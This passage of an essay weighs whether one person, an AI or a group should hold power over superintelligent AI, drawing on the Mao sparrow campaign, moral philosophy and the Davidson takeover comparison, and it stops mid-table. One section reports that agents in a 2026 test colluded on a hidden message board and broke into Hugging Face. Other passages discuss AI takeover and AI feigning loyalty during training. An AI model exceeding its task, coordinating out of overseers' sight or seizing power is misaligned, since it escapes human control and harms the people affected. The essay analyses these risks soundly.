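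False reports made the shortage much deadlier. Local officials exaggerated their harvests, so the government went on exporting food while people starved. Frank and colleagues found that the government raised grain quotas in the counties that had lost the most sparrows, probably because it expected them to have the best harvests. In 1960 a vice premier, Tan Zhenlin, was still announcing that yields had grown steadily now that the sparrows were gone. The government didn't adjust the quotas properly until 1961, and Frank and colleagues doubt that the loss of the sparrows would have caused so many deaths without those quotas.

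Mao had sparrows killed to help feed people, and he gained nothing obvious for himself. VoxDev describes the reasoning as "not irrational on its face". It is much harder to see good intentions in his treatment of critics, which kept the harvest reports false. In the summer of 1959, he dismissed the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the Great Leap Forward, and a campaign against other critics followed. Officials who saw this had a strong reason to report good harvests even when harvests were poor.

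The decision about sparrows holds up against both of Shah's objections, since it seems to have been well-meant and Mao clearly had the power to impose it, but the famine as a whole doesn't. Greater intelligence might have prevented the original mistake. It would have done less to correct the false reports, unless it came with a way to get the truth from frightened people. A ruler with obedient AI could measure the harvest by satellite instead of asking them.

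The campaign also bears on Shah's question about undoing mistakes. In November 1959, the party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sent Mao a detailed report on what sparrows eat. Mao read it, and in March 1960 he replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list. China is said to have imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union, though Frank and colleagues found this hard to confirm. By 1965, rice and wheat harvests in the affected counties had largely recovered. This gives Shah's view some support, because even an error on this scale was far from ending humanity. But China could recover partly because sparrows, and people who disagreed with Mao, survived outside the country, and someone who ruled the whole world might have no outside source of either.

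### When planners do harm, and when they do good

The political scientist James C. Scott described a general pattern behind disasters of this sort in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). Its chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism* covers planners who wanted to redesign all of society in order to improve people's lives. Scott thought the worst results needed four conditions:

- The state simplifies society and nature into categories that it can count and manage.
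- The planners have enormous confidence in science and technical progress.
- The state can use its power without restraint.
- The rest of society is too weak to resist.

In a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *High Modernism* (2014), Scott calls simplification as vital to people's welfare and freedom as it is to a would-be despot, since a government can't pay pensions without a list of pensioners. But simplified categories cause trouble because of what they leave out. The blog post *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) explains his contrast between official science and *metis*, the practical knowledge that people gain by living and working in a particular place.

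The sparrow campaign fits most of this, since it treated a whole species as grain thieves, but it reverses the contrast between local and expert knowledge. Farmers had complained about the sparrows, and academic scientists defended them. The farmers could see birds eating grain, but not the insects that would have hatched without the birds. Local knowledge alone would not have saved the harvest, and expert knowledge could not save it while Mao was free to ignore the scientists.

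This supports a criticism in *a review of seeing like a state in six tweets*, which compares Scott's list to blaming a wildfire on dry weather, brush, wind and a committed arsonist. The reviewer thinks unrestrained power, the arsonist in this comparison, deserves most of the blame. That seems fair in the sparrow case, because Zhu's objection would have been enough to delay the campaign in a country where he could have campaigned against it.

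Yet the same party's concentrated power also did great good. After 1978 its leaders still allowed no opposition but, as Frank and colleagues note, moved away from mass campaigns towards gradual experiments. In one village in Anhui province, farmers secretly divided the collective's land among their households. Officials let the arrangement continue when harvests improved, then allowed it to spread. China's grain output rose by about a third between 1978 and 1984. By the World Bank's count, close to 800 million people escaped extreme poverty over the next four decades.

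Much of this success came from reversing the party's own earlier policies and letting farmers make decisions again. It also depended on leaders being willing to wait for results, which they did not always do. In 1980 the same leadership extended the one-child policy to the whole country without a comparable trial, partly because of a missile scientist's population forecasts, and the policy lasted 35 years.

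## Whether long reflection would make a powerful person better

A long life gives the schoolteacher more time to go wrong, but she could also use that time to improve. In a thousand subjective years, she could read everything written about ethics, listen to the people she has harmed, and change her mind as often as she needed to.

Long reflection by a powerful person would help other people only if three things were true. She would have to choose to reflect, which means examining and revising her own values through reasoning, learning and experience. Her reflection would have to lead to particular values, rather than to whichever ones she happened to read about. And those values would have to be good for everyone else. Someone could be confident about any one of these and still doubt the other two.

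### Kindness when nobody can threaten you

Seth Herd, a cognitive scientist who works on AI safety, makes the fullest case for optimism in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026). (ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is AI far more capable than any human.) Herd grants that powerful people have usually got worse over time, but he blames the competition for power and argues that "secure power probably purifies".

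He assumes that most people are basically good, meaning only that they have more goodwill than ill will towards others. Their behaviour, and eventually their character, depends heavily on the situation they think they are in. Every ruler so far has been in a bad situation. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured, so he had reason to suspect everybody. He needed his subjects' labour and taxes, and his advisers told him what he wanted to hear. Somebody with a loyal superintelligent AI and no rivals would be safe, could make all her subjects rich with one order, and could get the truth by asking.

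Herd uses Russian landowners in the last decades of serfdom as an example. In his account, they were selfish but seldom sadistic, they would have become poor if they had freed their serfs, and some of the worst treatment came from nobles close to ruin. He says everything he knows about the period came from asking AI models. He also cites a Soviet regional party chief to show the harm that bad information does. The chief promised Nikita Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years, and then killed himself.

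Herd estimates that if one powerful person controls such an AI, the chance of a good or very good outcome is 90–99% and the chance of a horrific one is 1–10%. He stresses that these are guesses, and he would prefer that nobody build such an AI until people understand it better.

Part of his case doesn't depend on the ruler becoming a better person. Suppose the teacher's enjoyment of her own spending rises with its logarithm, so that each doubling pleases her equally. Each dollar that goes to strangers gives her a constant satisfaction, equal to that of spending one more dollar on herself when she already spends a million a year. On a teacher's salary, she keeps everything. With a trillion dollars a year, she keeps one million and gives away the other 99.9999%, although her values haven't changed. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that, because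 of similar abundance, most people might do all right even under a dictator.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that this reasoning is weaker than it looks, because some selfish wants may never be satisfied. A person might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to herself. If the teacher always gets slightly more satisfaction per dollar from monuments than from helping strangers, the whole surplus goes on monuments. They also estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year on their wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that amount. Herd might fairly reply that billionaires still have rivals, and that 6% of a vastly larger economy would make everyone else rich.

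### One king, two countries

Herd's essay grew out of a debate with Vladimir Slepnev, who posts online as cousin_it. They exchanged drafts privately for about a month, and each revised his statement roughly ten times to address the other's points. They still disagreed when they stopped. Slepnev thinks that AI that obeys one person or a few would be terrible for everyone else.

His best example is Leopold II, king of the Belgians and personal owner of the Congo Free State. Leopold treated Belgians well while his agents in the Congo killed and mutilated people to extract rubber. Since the same man ruled both places, his character can't explain the difference. Slepnev attributes it to Leopold's far greater power over the Congolese. Herd points to the profits from rubber, which a ruler with superintelligent AI would not need. The example doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a parliament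 restrained Leopold in Belgium and he also had a fortune to make in the Congo. But it does show that a ruler can treat one group decently for decades without extending that decency to others.

Slepnev doubts that a ruler who didn't need people's labour would be any kinder. The early United States had little use for Native Americans' labour, and it took their land. A ruler rich enough to spare land for existing humans might still prefer to give it to new beings she had created to please her more. If she did want to help humans, she might force them to live by her religion or ideology.

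One of Herd's readers thought he had excused the powerful too easily. The reader argued that nearly everyone has sexual desires and could use more money, and that people are good when they don't hurt others to satisfy these wants. In the reader's view, a landowner who ruins a family for a small profit shows how little he cares about them. Herd answered that caring a little is still more than not caring at all, and that profit stops mattering to someone who can already have anything.

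Herd's answer covers money, but a ruler may still want things that money can't buy. Another reader pointed out that many people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might want to control what people believe. Herd agreed that people would still care about social standing. He thought the easiest way for a ruler to be admired would be to improve people's lives, and that few would enjoy forced admiration.

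The Swiss business students had nothing to fear from their followers either, and many of them became greedy anyway, so safety alone is not enough to make people kind. But Herd's argument depends on people having both safety and abundance, and no experiment has tested people who had both.

### Would she choose to reflect?

Herd expects long-term outcomes to depend more on decades or centuries of secure reflection than on a ruler's starting values. He imagines a ruler who hears critics call him a tyrant, a child and a buffoon, and asks his AI whether they have a point. A highly capable AI wouldn't flatter him by accident, so he would have to order it to. He would remember giving that order, which would make the flattery harder to live with than ordinary self-deception that people don't notice themselves doing.

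In a footnote, though, Herd concedes that leaders collect flatterers, stick to bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that these habits may lead them to give that order. Slepnev expects leaders to give it, and cites the US government's demand that the AI company Anthropic not restrict the government's use of its models. A third reader argued that comfort makes people complacent, because they mostly examine themselves when something is wrong with their lives, and that AI could offer them endless distractions before they do. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for, meets no difficulty unless he requests one, and never matures unless he thinks to ask for that too.

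Forethought distinguishes two motives that can produce the same behaviour. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that nothing she could do would be better. If she would switch on learning that something else was better, she wants to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call wanting the good *de dicto*. If she would carry on regardless, she just wants to help the poor, which is wanting the good *de re*. Only the first motive gives her a reason to find out whether she is wrong.

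Moorhouse and MacAskill think few people today have much desire to question their values and act on what they conclude. A politician hires advisers who share his outlook and asks them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. A man buying his wife a birthday present may suspect that, after countless years of moral reflection, he would see no reason to favour her over a stranger, but he buys the present anyway. An AI also couldn't convince him just by telling him what he would eventually conclude, which they compare to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

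Refusing to reflect isn't always bad for other people. The poor may be better off if Alice will help them whatever philosophers conclude. But refusing is bad if she starts with cruel or narrow values, because reflection is then the main thing that could change those values from within.

### The God-emperor question

Even a ruler with no interest in moral philosophy might improve by living among other people. In March 2025 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose survey of ways to make people smarter warned about value drift in emulations, asked what would happen if one person became "God-emperor" of everything, with an AI that obeyed them. He conjectured that over a long enough time the good parts of a person outweigh the bad ones, because the effects of the good parts accumulate more.

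He gave two reasons. The first is that almost everyone deeply wants to understand other people, to be understood by them, and to do things together that nobody could do alone. That takes real peers, who can surprise you and who have some say over their own future. An emperor who keeps everyone in complete subjection has no such peers, so this desire pulls him, perhaps weakly, towards setting people free. The second is that as people understand one another, they also pick up one another's ways of thinking, which spread from person to person until everybody is connected.

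His other reason was that knowing more about someone increases your capacity to love them more than it increases your capacity to hate them. You can hate a person you have barely met, and learning their life story adds little to that, but compassion requires knowing the details. Benson-Tilsen noted as an exception that someone who wants to hurt you can do it far more precisely if they know you well.

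Thane Ruthenis objected that all this assumes the emperor stays psychologically human for a very long time and keeps the rest of humanity around. The emperor might instead alter his mind, on purpose or by accident, into something no longer human. He might freeze his values at the start, live among flatterers, or put everyone else under a harsh regime and never think about them again. Ruthenis expected such rash decisions early on, when the emperor would have new powers and no experience of using them.

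Benson-Tilsen agreed that if the emperor stopped being human, "all bets are off". But he thought people don't want to cut out the core of their humanity. He also thought a properly obedient AI would not let the emperor do so without understanding the consequences, because it wouldn't just carry out an order with irreversible effects that its user didn't understand and would have objected to.

Ruthenis questioned whether obedience could include this, asking whether the AI would be obeying the emperor's impulse, what he would order after five minutes' thought, or what he would order after five days' thought. If it does what he knowingly tells it to, he can tell it to stop raising objections. If it refuses to influence him in any way, it can't do anything. And if it follows its own idea of what is good for him, it is no longer obedient. Benson-Tilsen thought this left out an obvious alternative,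 which is that the AI could help the emperor think through problems he would otherwise have started and abandoned.

They then argued about a racist emperor who surrounds himself with racist friends. Ruthenis said that the group would never have to learn anything about the people it despised, and that such groups don't seem to become less extreme on their own. Benson-Tilsen asked what the friends would be doing after a thousand years, or a million. He suggested that with nobody of another race around, racism would have little to do with their lives, and they would care about mathematics, literature and one another's minds. One day they might look back at the people they had shut away and find them interesting for the same reasons. Ruthenis thought they could just as easily invent companions who shared their prejudices, or wipe their own memories whenever they got bored.

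Ruthenis and Benson-Tilsen therefore disagree mainly about whether the emperor's early choices will leave him human and in the company of people he doesn't control. Ruthenis didn't expect him to go on living among such people, so he said that whether their company makes someone kinder would hardly affect his forecast. Benson-Tilsen did expect it, because people want company. The answer depends on whether people who want company want real people, who may refuse them, or only the feeling that good company gives.

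More time does not settle this in Benson-Tilsen's favour. Suppose that each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the emperor takes a lasting interest in the people outside his palace. Over a thousand years, he is practically certain to do so. But suppose there is also a 2 in 10,000 chance each day that he gives an order that rules this out for ever, such as telling his AI to remove his loneliness. One or the other is still practically certain to happen, but the chance that the interest comes first is only one in three, and even a million years would not raise it. An AI might raise it by making him wait before giving irreversible orders.

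One reader pointed out that nobody knows more about a person than their spouse does, yet many marriages end in bitterness. Benson-Tilsen replied that he meant the capacity for love, over thousands of years. Nobody can test that directly, and the closest large body of evidence concerns prejudice between groups. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp pooled 515 studies in 2006 and found that people who had more contact with another group were on average less prejudiced against it, with a modest correlation of about −.2. The link was stronger under certain conditions, including that the groups met as equals, which an emperor would struggle to do with anybody.

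### What she would want if she knew everything

Even if the teacher reflects for centuries with every fact available to her, we need a reason to treat her conclusions as better than the opinions she started with. Several philosophers have argued that what is good for a person, or what she really values, is whatever she would want under ideal conditions. These are called idealised values.

In 1986 Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie, who feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and reasons without mistakes. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for Lonnie.

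David Lewis proposed a similar theory of value in 1989. He held that to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes wants them without valuing them. On Lewis's theory, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. He accepted that people sufficiently unlike us might have different values.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argued that what we have reason to do in a situation is what we would want ourselves to do in it if we were fully rational. To be fully rational, we would need to have all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and desires that form a coherent whole. Smith held that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances, and that if they wouldn't, there would be no such reasons.

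The differences matter to the people the teacher rules. Railton's account of Lonnie's good covers only what is good for Lonnie, who might, with full information, want everyone else's milk. Railton gives a separate account of morality that counts everybody's interests equally. Only Smith's theory would guarantee that a fully rational ruler and her fully rational subjects agreed, and it does so by assuming that fully rational people would converge, which is in doubt.

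David Sobel objected in 1994 that nobody could have full information of the kind these theories need. Fully knowing what a life is like requires living it. To compare a city life with the life of an Amish farmer who has never known anything else, the idealised person must experience both. If she has already lived in the city, she can't experience the farm as somebody who knows nothing else. She could forget each life before beginning the next and recover all the memories at the end, but we would have little reason to trust the judgement of a person who suddenly remembers thousands of lives.

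Connie Rosati added in 1995 that so much experience would change a person's character, and the fully informed adviser might then be someone whose opinions no longer had any authority for the original person. In 2005 David Enoch asked why these philosophers idealise at all. We ask someone with a good watch for the time because she is more likely to be right about something that doesn't depend on her. But according to these theories, the ideal person's attitudes are what make things valuable, so there is no independent fact about value for her to be right about. These philosophers therefore need some other reason to prefer her attitudes to anyone else's.

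Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) illustrates this with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing off tiny flowing mirrors, though he thinks the lights probably aren't conscious. He can't explain why he wants this, except to say that it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. Carlsmith could create happy puppies instead, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith has no way to tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or is mistaken about what matters.

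To answer that, he would need a rule that separates learning from brainwashing. He considers three places it could come from:

- **The facts alone.** Full information prevents mistakes like Lonnie's, but it doesn't tell a person what to do when two things she wants for their own sake conflict.
- **Her present opinions about how to reflect.** These may conflict too, and they may be mistaken. Some people would choose to stop learning almost at once.
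- **The opinions she would have after reflecting.** This is circular, because somebody brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

### The same two books in two orders

The difficulty appears even if the teacher has only two books left to read. One argues that she should care about everybody equally, and the other that she should put her own people first. We can represent her view as a number from 0 (only her own people matter) to 1 (everyone matters equally). She starts at 0.5.

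She might respond to a book in many ways. She might move halfway from her present view towards the author's. She might instead average her original view with the views in every book she has read, counting each reading once. Or she might move halfway, but dismiss any book whose view is more than 0.6 away from her present one.

| How she reads | Book read first | View after both books | View after rereading both many times in that order |
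|---|---|---|---|
| Moves halfway | Equality | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Moves halfway | Loyalty | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Averages | Equality | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Averages | Loyalty | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Moves halfway, dismisses distant views | Equality | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Moves halfway, dismisses distant views | Loyalty | 0.25 | 0.00 |

In every case she has read both books, so she has all the information there is. If she always moves halfway toward the view in the book she is reading, the last book influences her most, however often she rereads them. If she dismisses views far from her own, her conclusions depend entirely on which book she read first, and a long life of study turns a mild preference into fanaticism. The racist emperor and his friends would be readers of this second kind.

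Neither book covers how to weigh what she reads. Averaging gives the same result whichever book she reads first, but it isn't neutral, because the result depends on which books the library holds. With three books for loyalty and one for equality, she would finish at 0.30, so whoever chose the books would help decide her values. She could count each distinct argument once instead of each book, but then she would have to judge which arguments are distinct.

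She could also have copies of herself read in different orders and compare the results. Ten books can be read in more than 3.6 million orders, but someone with enough computers could try them all. If all the copies agreed, she would have good reason to trust the answer. If they didn't, she would know that her conclusions depended on chance, but would still have to choose between them.

Carlsmith thinks disagreement among a person's idealised selves may be tolerable. Hardly any of his own idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be fairly sure that those would be mistakes for him. Where they disagree, he concludes that no hypothetical self has final authority and that people must partly create their values by choosing. That may be a good way for one person to live, but it is less comforting when that person governs everyone else.

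### How far present agreement goes

Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that reflection would bring people's values closer together, even though most people already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good and that cruelty is bad. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree that they are good while disagreeing about what they are for. People have also reflected very little so far, and their views could move further apart as they reflect more, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles.

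Some of the agreement also comes from pressure. In 1890 Wilford Woodruff, the president of the Mormon Church, announced a revelation against polygamy after years of pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Herd expects people to improve once nobody can threaten them, but Woodruff might never have had that revelation if no government could have threatened him.

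Past moral progress is also weak evidence that long reflection would make a powerful person better. Our values came out of the same history, so we would probably see that history as progress wherever it had led. Even where the progress was real, its cause may not continue. Many groups won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others, but chickens can't do that, and neither could artificial minds designed never to complain.

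Moorhouse and MacAskill then ask whether people would converge on the correct moral view and act on it, even in good conditions. If there are moral truths, they may be so strange that people don't want to follow them. If believing that something is right is enough by itself to motivate people to do it, they may avoid learning what is right, as some avoid appeals for charity. If belief doesn't motivate them, they may learn what is right and do nothing. If there are no moral truths, there is little reason to expect people with different starting points to reach the same view. Carlsmith noted that even utilitarians might want different kinds of bliss.

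They conclude that such convergence is unlikely, though they report that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a dictator would probably discover what is good and bring it about. But their standard is very demanding. They ask whether the future would achieve most of its possible value, and they believe only a narrow range of futures would. The teacher's subjects need much less. They would be safe if she left them alive, free and reasonably well off wherever her reflection might lead, even if the possible outcomes had little else in common. In the example of the two books, they could probably accept 0.33 or 0.67, but the people she doesn't count as her own could not accept 0.

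### Thinking in a sheltered place

If power and strange situations distort people's thinking, one possible remedy is to do the thinking away from both. In 2018 Wei Dai proposed an AI whose final goal depends on what a group of emulated people would conclude after long reflection. They would live together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. Nothing would force them into situations their values couldn't handle, and no powerful outsider could manipulate them.

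Simulating all this would probably take too much computing power at first. Dai therefore suggested telling the AI that it could initially learn from real people as a guide to what the sheltered group would want. If the real people later became corrupted, the AI might by then be capable enough to work out the group's conclusions directly instead.

Rohin Shah objected that people who live through a situation often understand it better than people who reason about it from a distance. His example was Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who defended waterboarding as an interrogation technique until he volunteered to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens presumably already knew that it was very unpleasant, but the experience still taught him something that people in a comfortable shelter might never learn.

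Paul Christiano answered that the sheltered people could have any experience they thought would improve their views, including that one. The shelter is meant to let them choose their experiences for this purpose, instead of having to take whatever technology and competition force on them. Dai added that they could wait until they were ready. Shah, who had first thought the idea was for them to avoid such experiences altogether, accepted this.

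Christiano acknowledged that the arrangement might still distort people's judgement in other ways. Slepnev had pointed out that they might conclude they were in a simulation and behave differently because of it. Dai had noticed that selfish people in the shelter might reach conclusions that benefited themselves instead of the real people they stood for.

Slepnev also distrusted relying on reflection at all, because he thought it leads people astray and their instincts stop them. Someone might reason that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and be stopped by a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong. Dai again answered that instincts can't be trusted in unfamiliar cases. If a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed conscious, few people would trust their instincts about whether it was wrong to switch it off, or whether saving the game first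 would make it all right.

People in a shelter have a clear advantage over Herd's ruler, who reflects while she governs. They have no subjects, so they have less reason to prefer conclusions that excuse what they have already done. But making the shelter "familiar" creates a problem. A familiar and supportive environment for a Virginia planter of 1750 would be a comfortable house full of other planters. They might reflect together for centuries, with nobody to threaten or manipulate them, and never hear from an enslaved person. Inviting enslaved people in would help, but somebody outside would have to insist on it, and that person would be correcting the planters' values before the planters had begun to reflect.

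### How long other people would have to wait

Herd does not expect reflection to improve everyone. He thinks it makes a person's values more consistent, which is good if those values are good on balance, but could make a confused and occasionally merciful sadist consistently cruel. He thinks very few people are like that, though competition for power gives them an advantage.

He also expects the early years might be rough even under a ruler who turned out well. He jokes about a ruler called Sam whose subjects must celebrate "Samday" every week for a decade or a millennium, and doubts that anybody could hold a grudge for centuries. But if a ruler commands AI and still thinks at ordinary speed, a grudge that takes her 300 years to outgrow would last through about ten generations of her subjects.

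If the teacher were an emulation, the same 300 years would take less than four calendar months, so she could do much of her reflecting before she gave any orders. But this only works if she puts off using her power until she has finished, and during those centuries, conversation with the people she was going to govern would be very slow for her.

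## Whether one trusted person is safer than an AI, a group or divided power

Nobody can be certain that the schoolteacher will turn out well, however long she reflects. But anyone deciding whether to give her power only has to compare her with the alternative. A 10% chance that she causes a disaster is a good reason to refuse her power if the alternative carries a 2% chance, and a good reason to give it to her if the alternative carries a 40% chance.

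### Handing somebody the keys

Some people who have thought hard about the dangers of power would still give it to someone they knew well. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky examined Paul Christiano's plan to build powerful AI out of accurate imitations of people, which raised the question of whether any real person was good enough to imitate. He named Christiano and Carl Shulman, another researcher on the long-term effects of AI, and wrote that he was "pretty much okay with somebody giving them the keys to the universe" and that he expected them to hand the keys back later.

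This is surprising from someone who had argued that evolution leaves people unable to tell beforehand whether power will corrupt them. Part of the explanation may be that the power is only lent. A person who holds it for a month has little time to drift or to make many irreversible decisions. But if power does change people, their intention to give it back is probably among the first things to change.

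Christiano says he likes to think the world should be unusually happy to give him power, and that he would expect to give it away quickly. But he doesn't think this makes him "aligned with humanity", because there is nobody, except perhaps himself, whose wishes he would serve as faithfully as we want an AI to serve its users. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, would feel fairly comfortable if Christiano, Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo himself became a vastly improved emulation. He thinks even a random person would probably turn out all right, but that the chance of catastrophe would be too high.

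Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, take the opposite view on whether to trust people who control AI far more capable than any human: "Plausibly, no human can be trusted with that amount of power." They don't argue for this claim at length. Their main argument is that an AI that serves one group perfectly gives no weight to anyone else's wishes, except where the group cares about them. Making AI more obedient therefore reduces the risk that it takes over but increases the risk that its users do.

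For about three centuries the Roman republic appointed a dictator in emergencies, normally for no more than six months. Dozens of dictators gave the power back, but the senate and an army of citizens could have punished them for keeping it. In 82 BC Sulla took the office with an army behind him and no time limit. He resigned, but Julius Caesar later had himself made dictator for life. The early dictators are good evidence that people return power when others can make them, but nobody would be able to make the teacher return it.

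Knowing somebody well is also weaker evidence than it seems. Yudkowsky knew Christiano as a colleague with ordinary power, and the earlier example of lessons and play showed that people with very different values can behave identically until somebody removes the limits. Some people also hide what they are like. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, define malevolent people as those with strongly manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits. They argue that the most dangerous ones have good self-control, never see a therapist or a judge, and may pose as selfless. *What is malevolence?*, a later study, adds that these traits are compatible with moral convictions, so a candidate with sincere principles may still have them.

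Suppose 1% of the public are malevolent, but they make up 10% of the 1,000 people who apply for a position of great power, because power attracts them. (These numbers are invented.) A personality test rejects 90% of the malevolent applicants and 10% of the others. It passes 10 malevolent people and 810 others, so about 1.2% of those who pass are malevolent. A person picked at random from the public would be slightly less likely to be malevolent. If the malevolent applicants learn to pass as often as the others, the figure goes back up to 10%, and the test makes people more confident without reducing the risk. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that nobody can fake, and suggest asking people who have worked with the candidate.

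### Whether an AI would treat people better

Instead of trusting a person, people might be better off with an AI in charge. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares the two in a rough research note and leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad. The argument goes like this:

1. Today's AI models are more patient, honest and unselfish than people.
2. This follows from how people and AIs come about. Evolution and daily life often reward people for being selfish when they can get away with it. Developers reward AI for seeming kind and helpful, and can monitor its behaviour, and even its thinking, far more closely than anyone can monitor a child's.
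3. A future AI will therefore probably live up to human moral standards better than a person picked at random.
4. But an AI or a person that takes over is not a random one. Those willing to seize power are probably worse than average for their kind.
5. A person who seizes power is likely to be self-obsessed and callous, and may be vengeful or sadistic. An AI that seizes power has failed to learn to accept correction, but it may still have learned most of the values its makers wanted.
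6. An AI capable of taking over would also make fewer enormous blunders, though a person who followed AI advice might do as well.

The fourth premise matters most, and Davidson explains it with two bell curves. One shows how good a random person's values might be, and the other shows how good an AI's might be. The AI curve is centred on better values but is much wider, because we know roughly what people are like and are much less sure about future AI. A vertical line marks how bad the values of a person or an AI must be for them to seize power. Only the part of each curve on the bad side of the line counts.

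In an invented example, people's values have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AIs' values have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. Any person or AI scoring below −2 seizes power. About 2% of people do, with an average score of −2.4, and about 16% of AIs do, with an average of −3.6. The average AI has better values than the average person, but the AIs that seize power have worse values than the people who do, because AIs' values are harder to predict.

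Davidson then says that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on how much they respect the law and other people's rights, and only partly on how good their aims are, so the line isn't quite the right way to think about it. A person or an AI with excellent aims might seize power to pursue them. In the table below, the same shares of people and AIs seize power as before, but the link between good values and unwillingness to seize power weakens from row to row.

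| Correlation between good values and unwillingness to seize power | Average score of people who seize power | Average score of AIs that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |
| 0.5 | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

With these numbers, the AI comes out ahead if the correlation is below about 0.45. Davidson suspects that the correlation is strong in people but weak in AI, because it may be much harder to teach an AI to accept correction than to teach it good values. If the correlation were 0.3 for AI and 0.5 for people, the scores would be −0.4 and −1.2. But nobody has measured either correlation, and the conclusion depends on them.

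#### Replies to Davidson

One objection from readers of the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was that AI models only act nicely. A sufficiently clever AI would behave well during training whatever its goals, because good behaviour is rewarded, so training couldn't distinguish a kind AI from one waiting for a chance to misbehave. Someone replied that Claude would probably stay nice even if it knew it had complete power over you. The objector largely accepted this about the Claude of the time, but not about a far more capable successor. Glaucon had the same doubt about the just man with the ring, and an AI's good behaviour before it has that kind of power can't settle the question either.

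Another reader thought that the comparison depends on how hard it is to give AI the values we want. If it is easy, an AI that took over might well be kind. If it is hard, AI takeovers are more likely, and an AI that took over would have more or less random aims. A takeover would therefore be evidence that the AI has bad values, which is a second selection effect in addition to Davidson's.

The strongest objection in practice, it seems to me, is that even a bad human ruler would probably want humanity to survive. Hardly anyone wants it to die out, and even a cruel ruler usually wants other people around to love, admire or fear him. As long as people survive, things may improve. An AI with strange aims may have no use for people.

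Somebody replied that every ruler so far has needed other people. Hitler needed allies and soldiers, and if he could have replaced everyone with AI companions he liked better, he might have killed nearly everybody. Whether people would accept such substitutes is an open question, which Benson-Tilsen and Ruthenis also disagreed about when discussing the emperor's company. A sadist, by contrast, could keep people alive in conditions worse than death, which an indifferent AI would have no reason to do.

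#### How AI agents have behaved since

Davidson's first premise was about models that mostly talked to people. By 2026 models also worked for long periods in large teams, where their behaviour was less reassuring. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, quotes the reasoning of an agent that knew the attack was outside its task: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

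The agents weren't cruel, and METR thought most of them were trying to find out how the test was scored. The incident weakens the first two premises, though it doesn't show that AI is worse than people, who also cheat when their colleagues do. The models' good behaviour in conversation didn't carry over to unsupervised work, and their makers weren't watching them as closely as the argument assumes. Davidson had allowed for something like this, warning that future models would learn mostly from automatically scored tasks, which reward finishing the job and not kindness. An AI that ran the world would be doing that kind of work.

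#### Choosing an AI instead of losing to one

Davidson's selection effect applies to people who seize power, but the schoolteacher simply woke up with hers. It is fairer to compare her with an AI that people deliberately put in charge, and in that comparison the first three premises matter more than the last three. Even if the average AI is better than a random person, it may not be better than somebody chosen for her decency, though the choice is only as reliable as the test used to make it.

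A deliberately chosen AI has one clear advantage over her. People could appoint a fixed version that doesn't learn, so its values could not drift or be changed by power. A reader of Davidson's note imagined it as a "guardian" with a term of office, after which people could vote to replace it. It would keep its original mistakes for the whole term, but that could be ten years rather than a thousand. The arrangement depends on the AI leaving when its term ends.

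The choice between a person and an AI may be less clear than it sounds, because a person who commands AI relies on its reports and acts through it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that someone might seize power using AI that only pretended to be loyal, and rule until the AI took over. According to a comment on the forum version, *AI-enabled coups*, this would be easy because somebody staging a coup can't ask many people to help check the AI, and so has to trust it just when giving it the most power.

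### Five judges

A group can protect people from any one member's mistakes. Suppose that every grave act needs the approval of all five judges on a panel, and that each judge approves 10% of disastrous acts. If their mistakes are independent, the panel approves one in 100,000 disastrous acts (0.1<sup>5</sup>).

Now suppose 2% of disastrous acts would fool anyone with the judges' education and sources of information, so all five judges approve them. Each judge still approves 10% of disastrous acts in total, so only a fifth of each judge's errors are shared.

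| Who must approve | Disastrous acts approved, independent errors | Disastrous acts approved, a fifth of errors shared | Good acts approved, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
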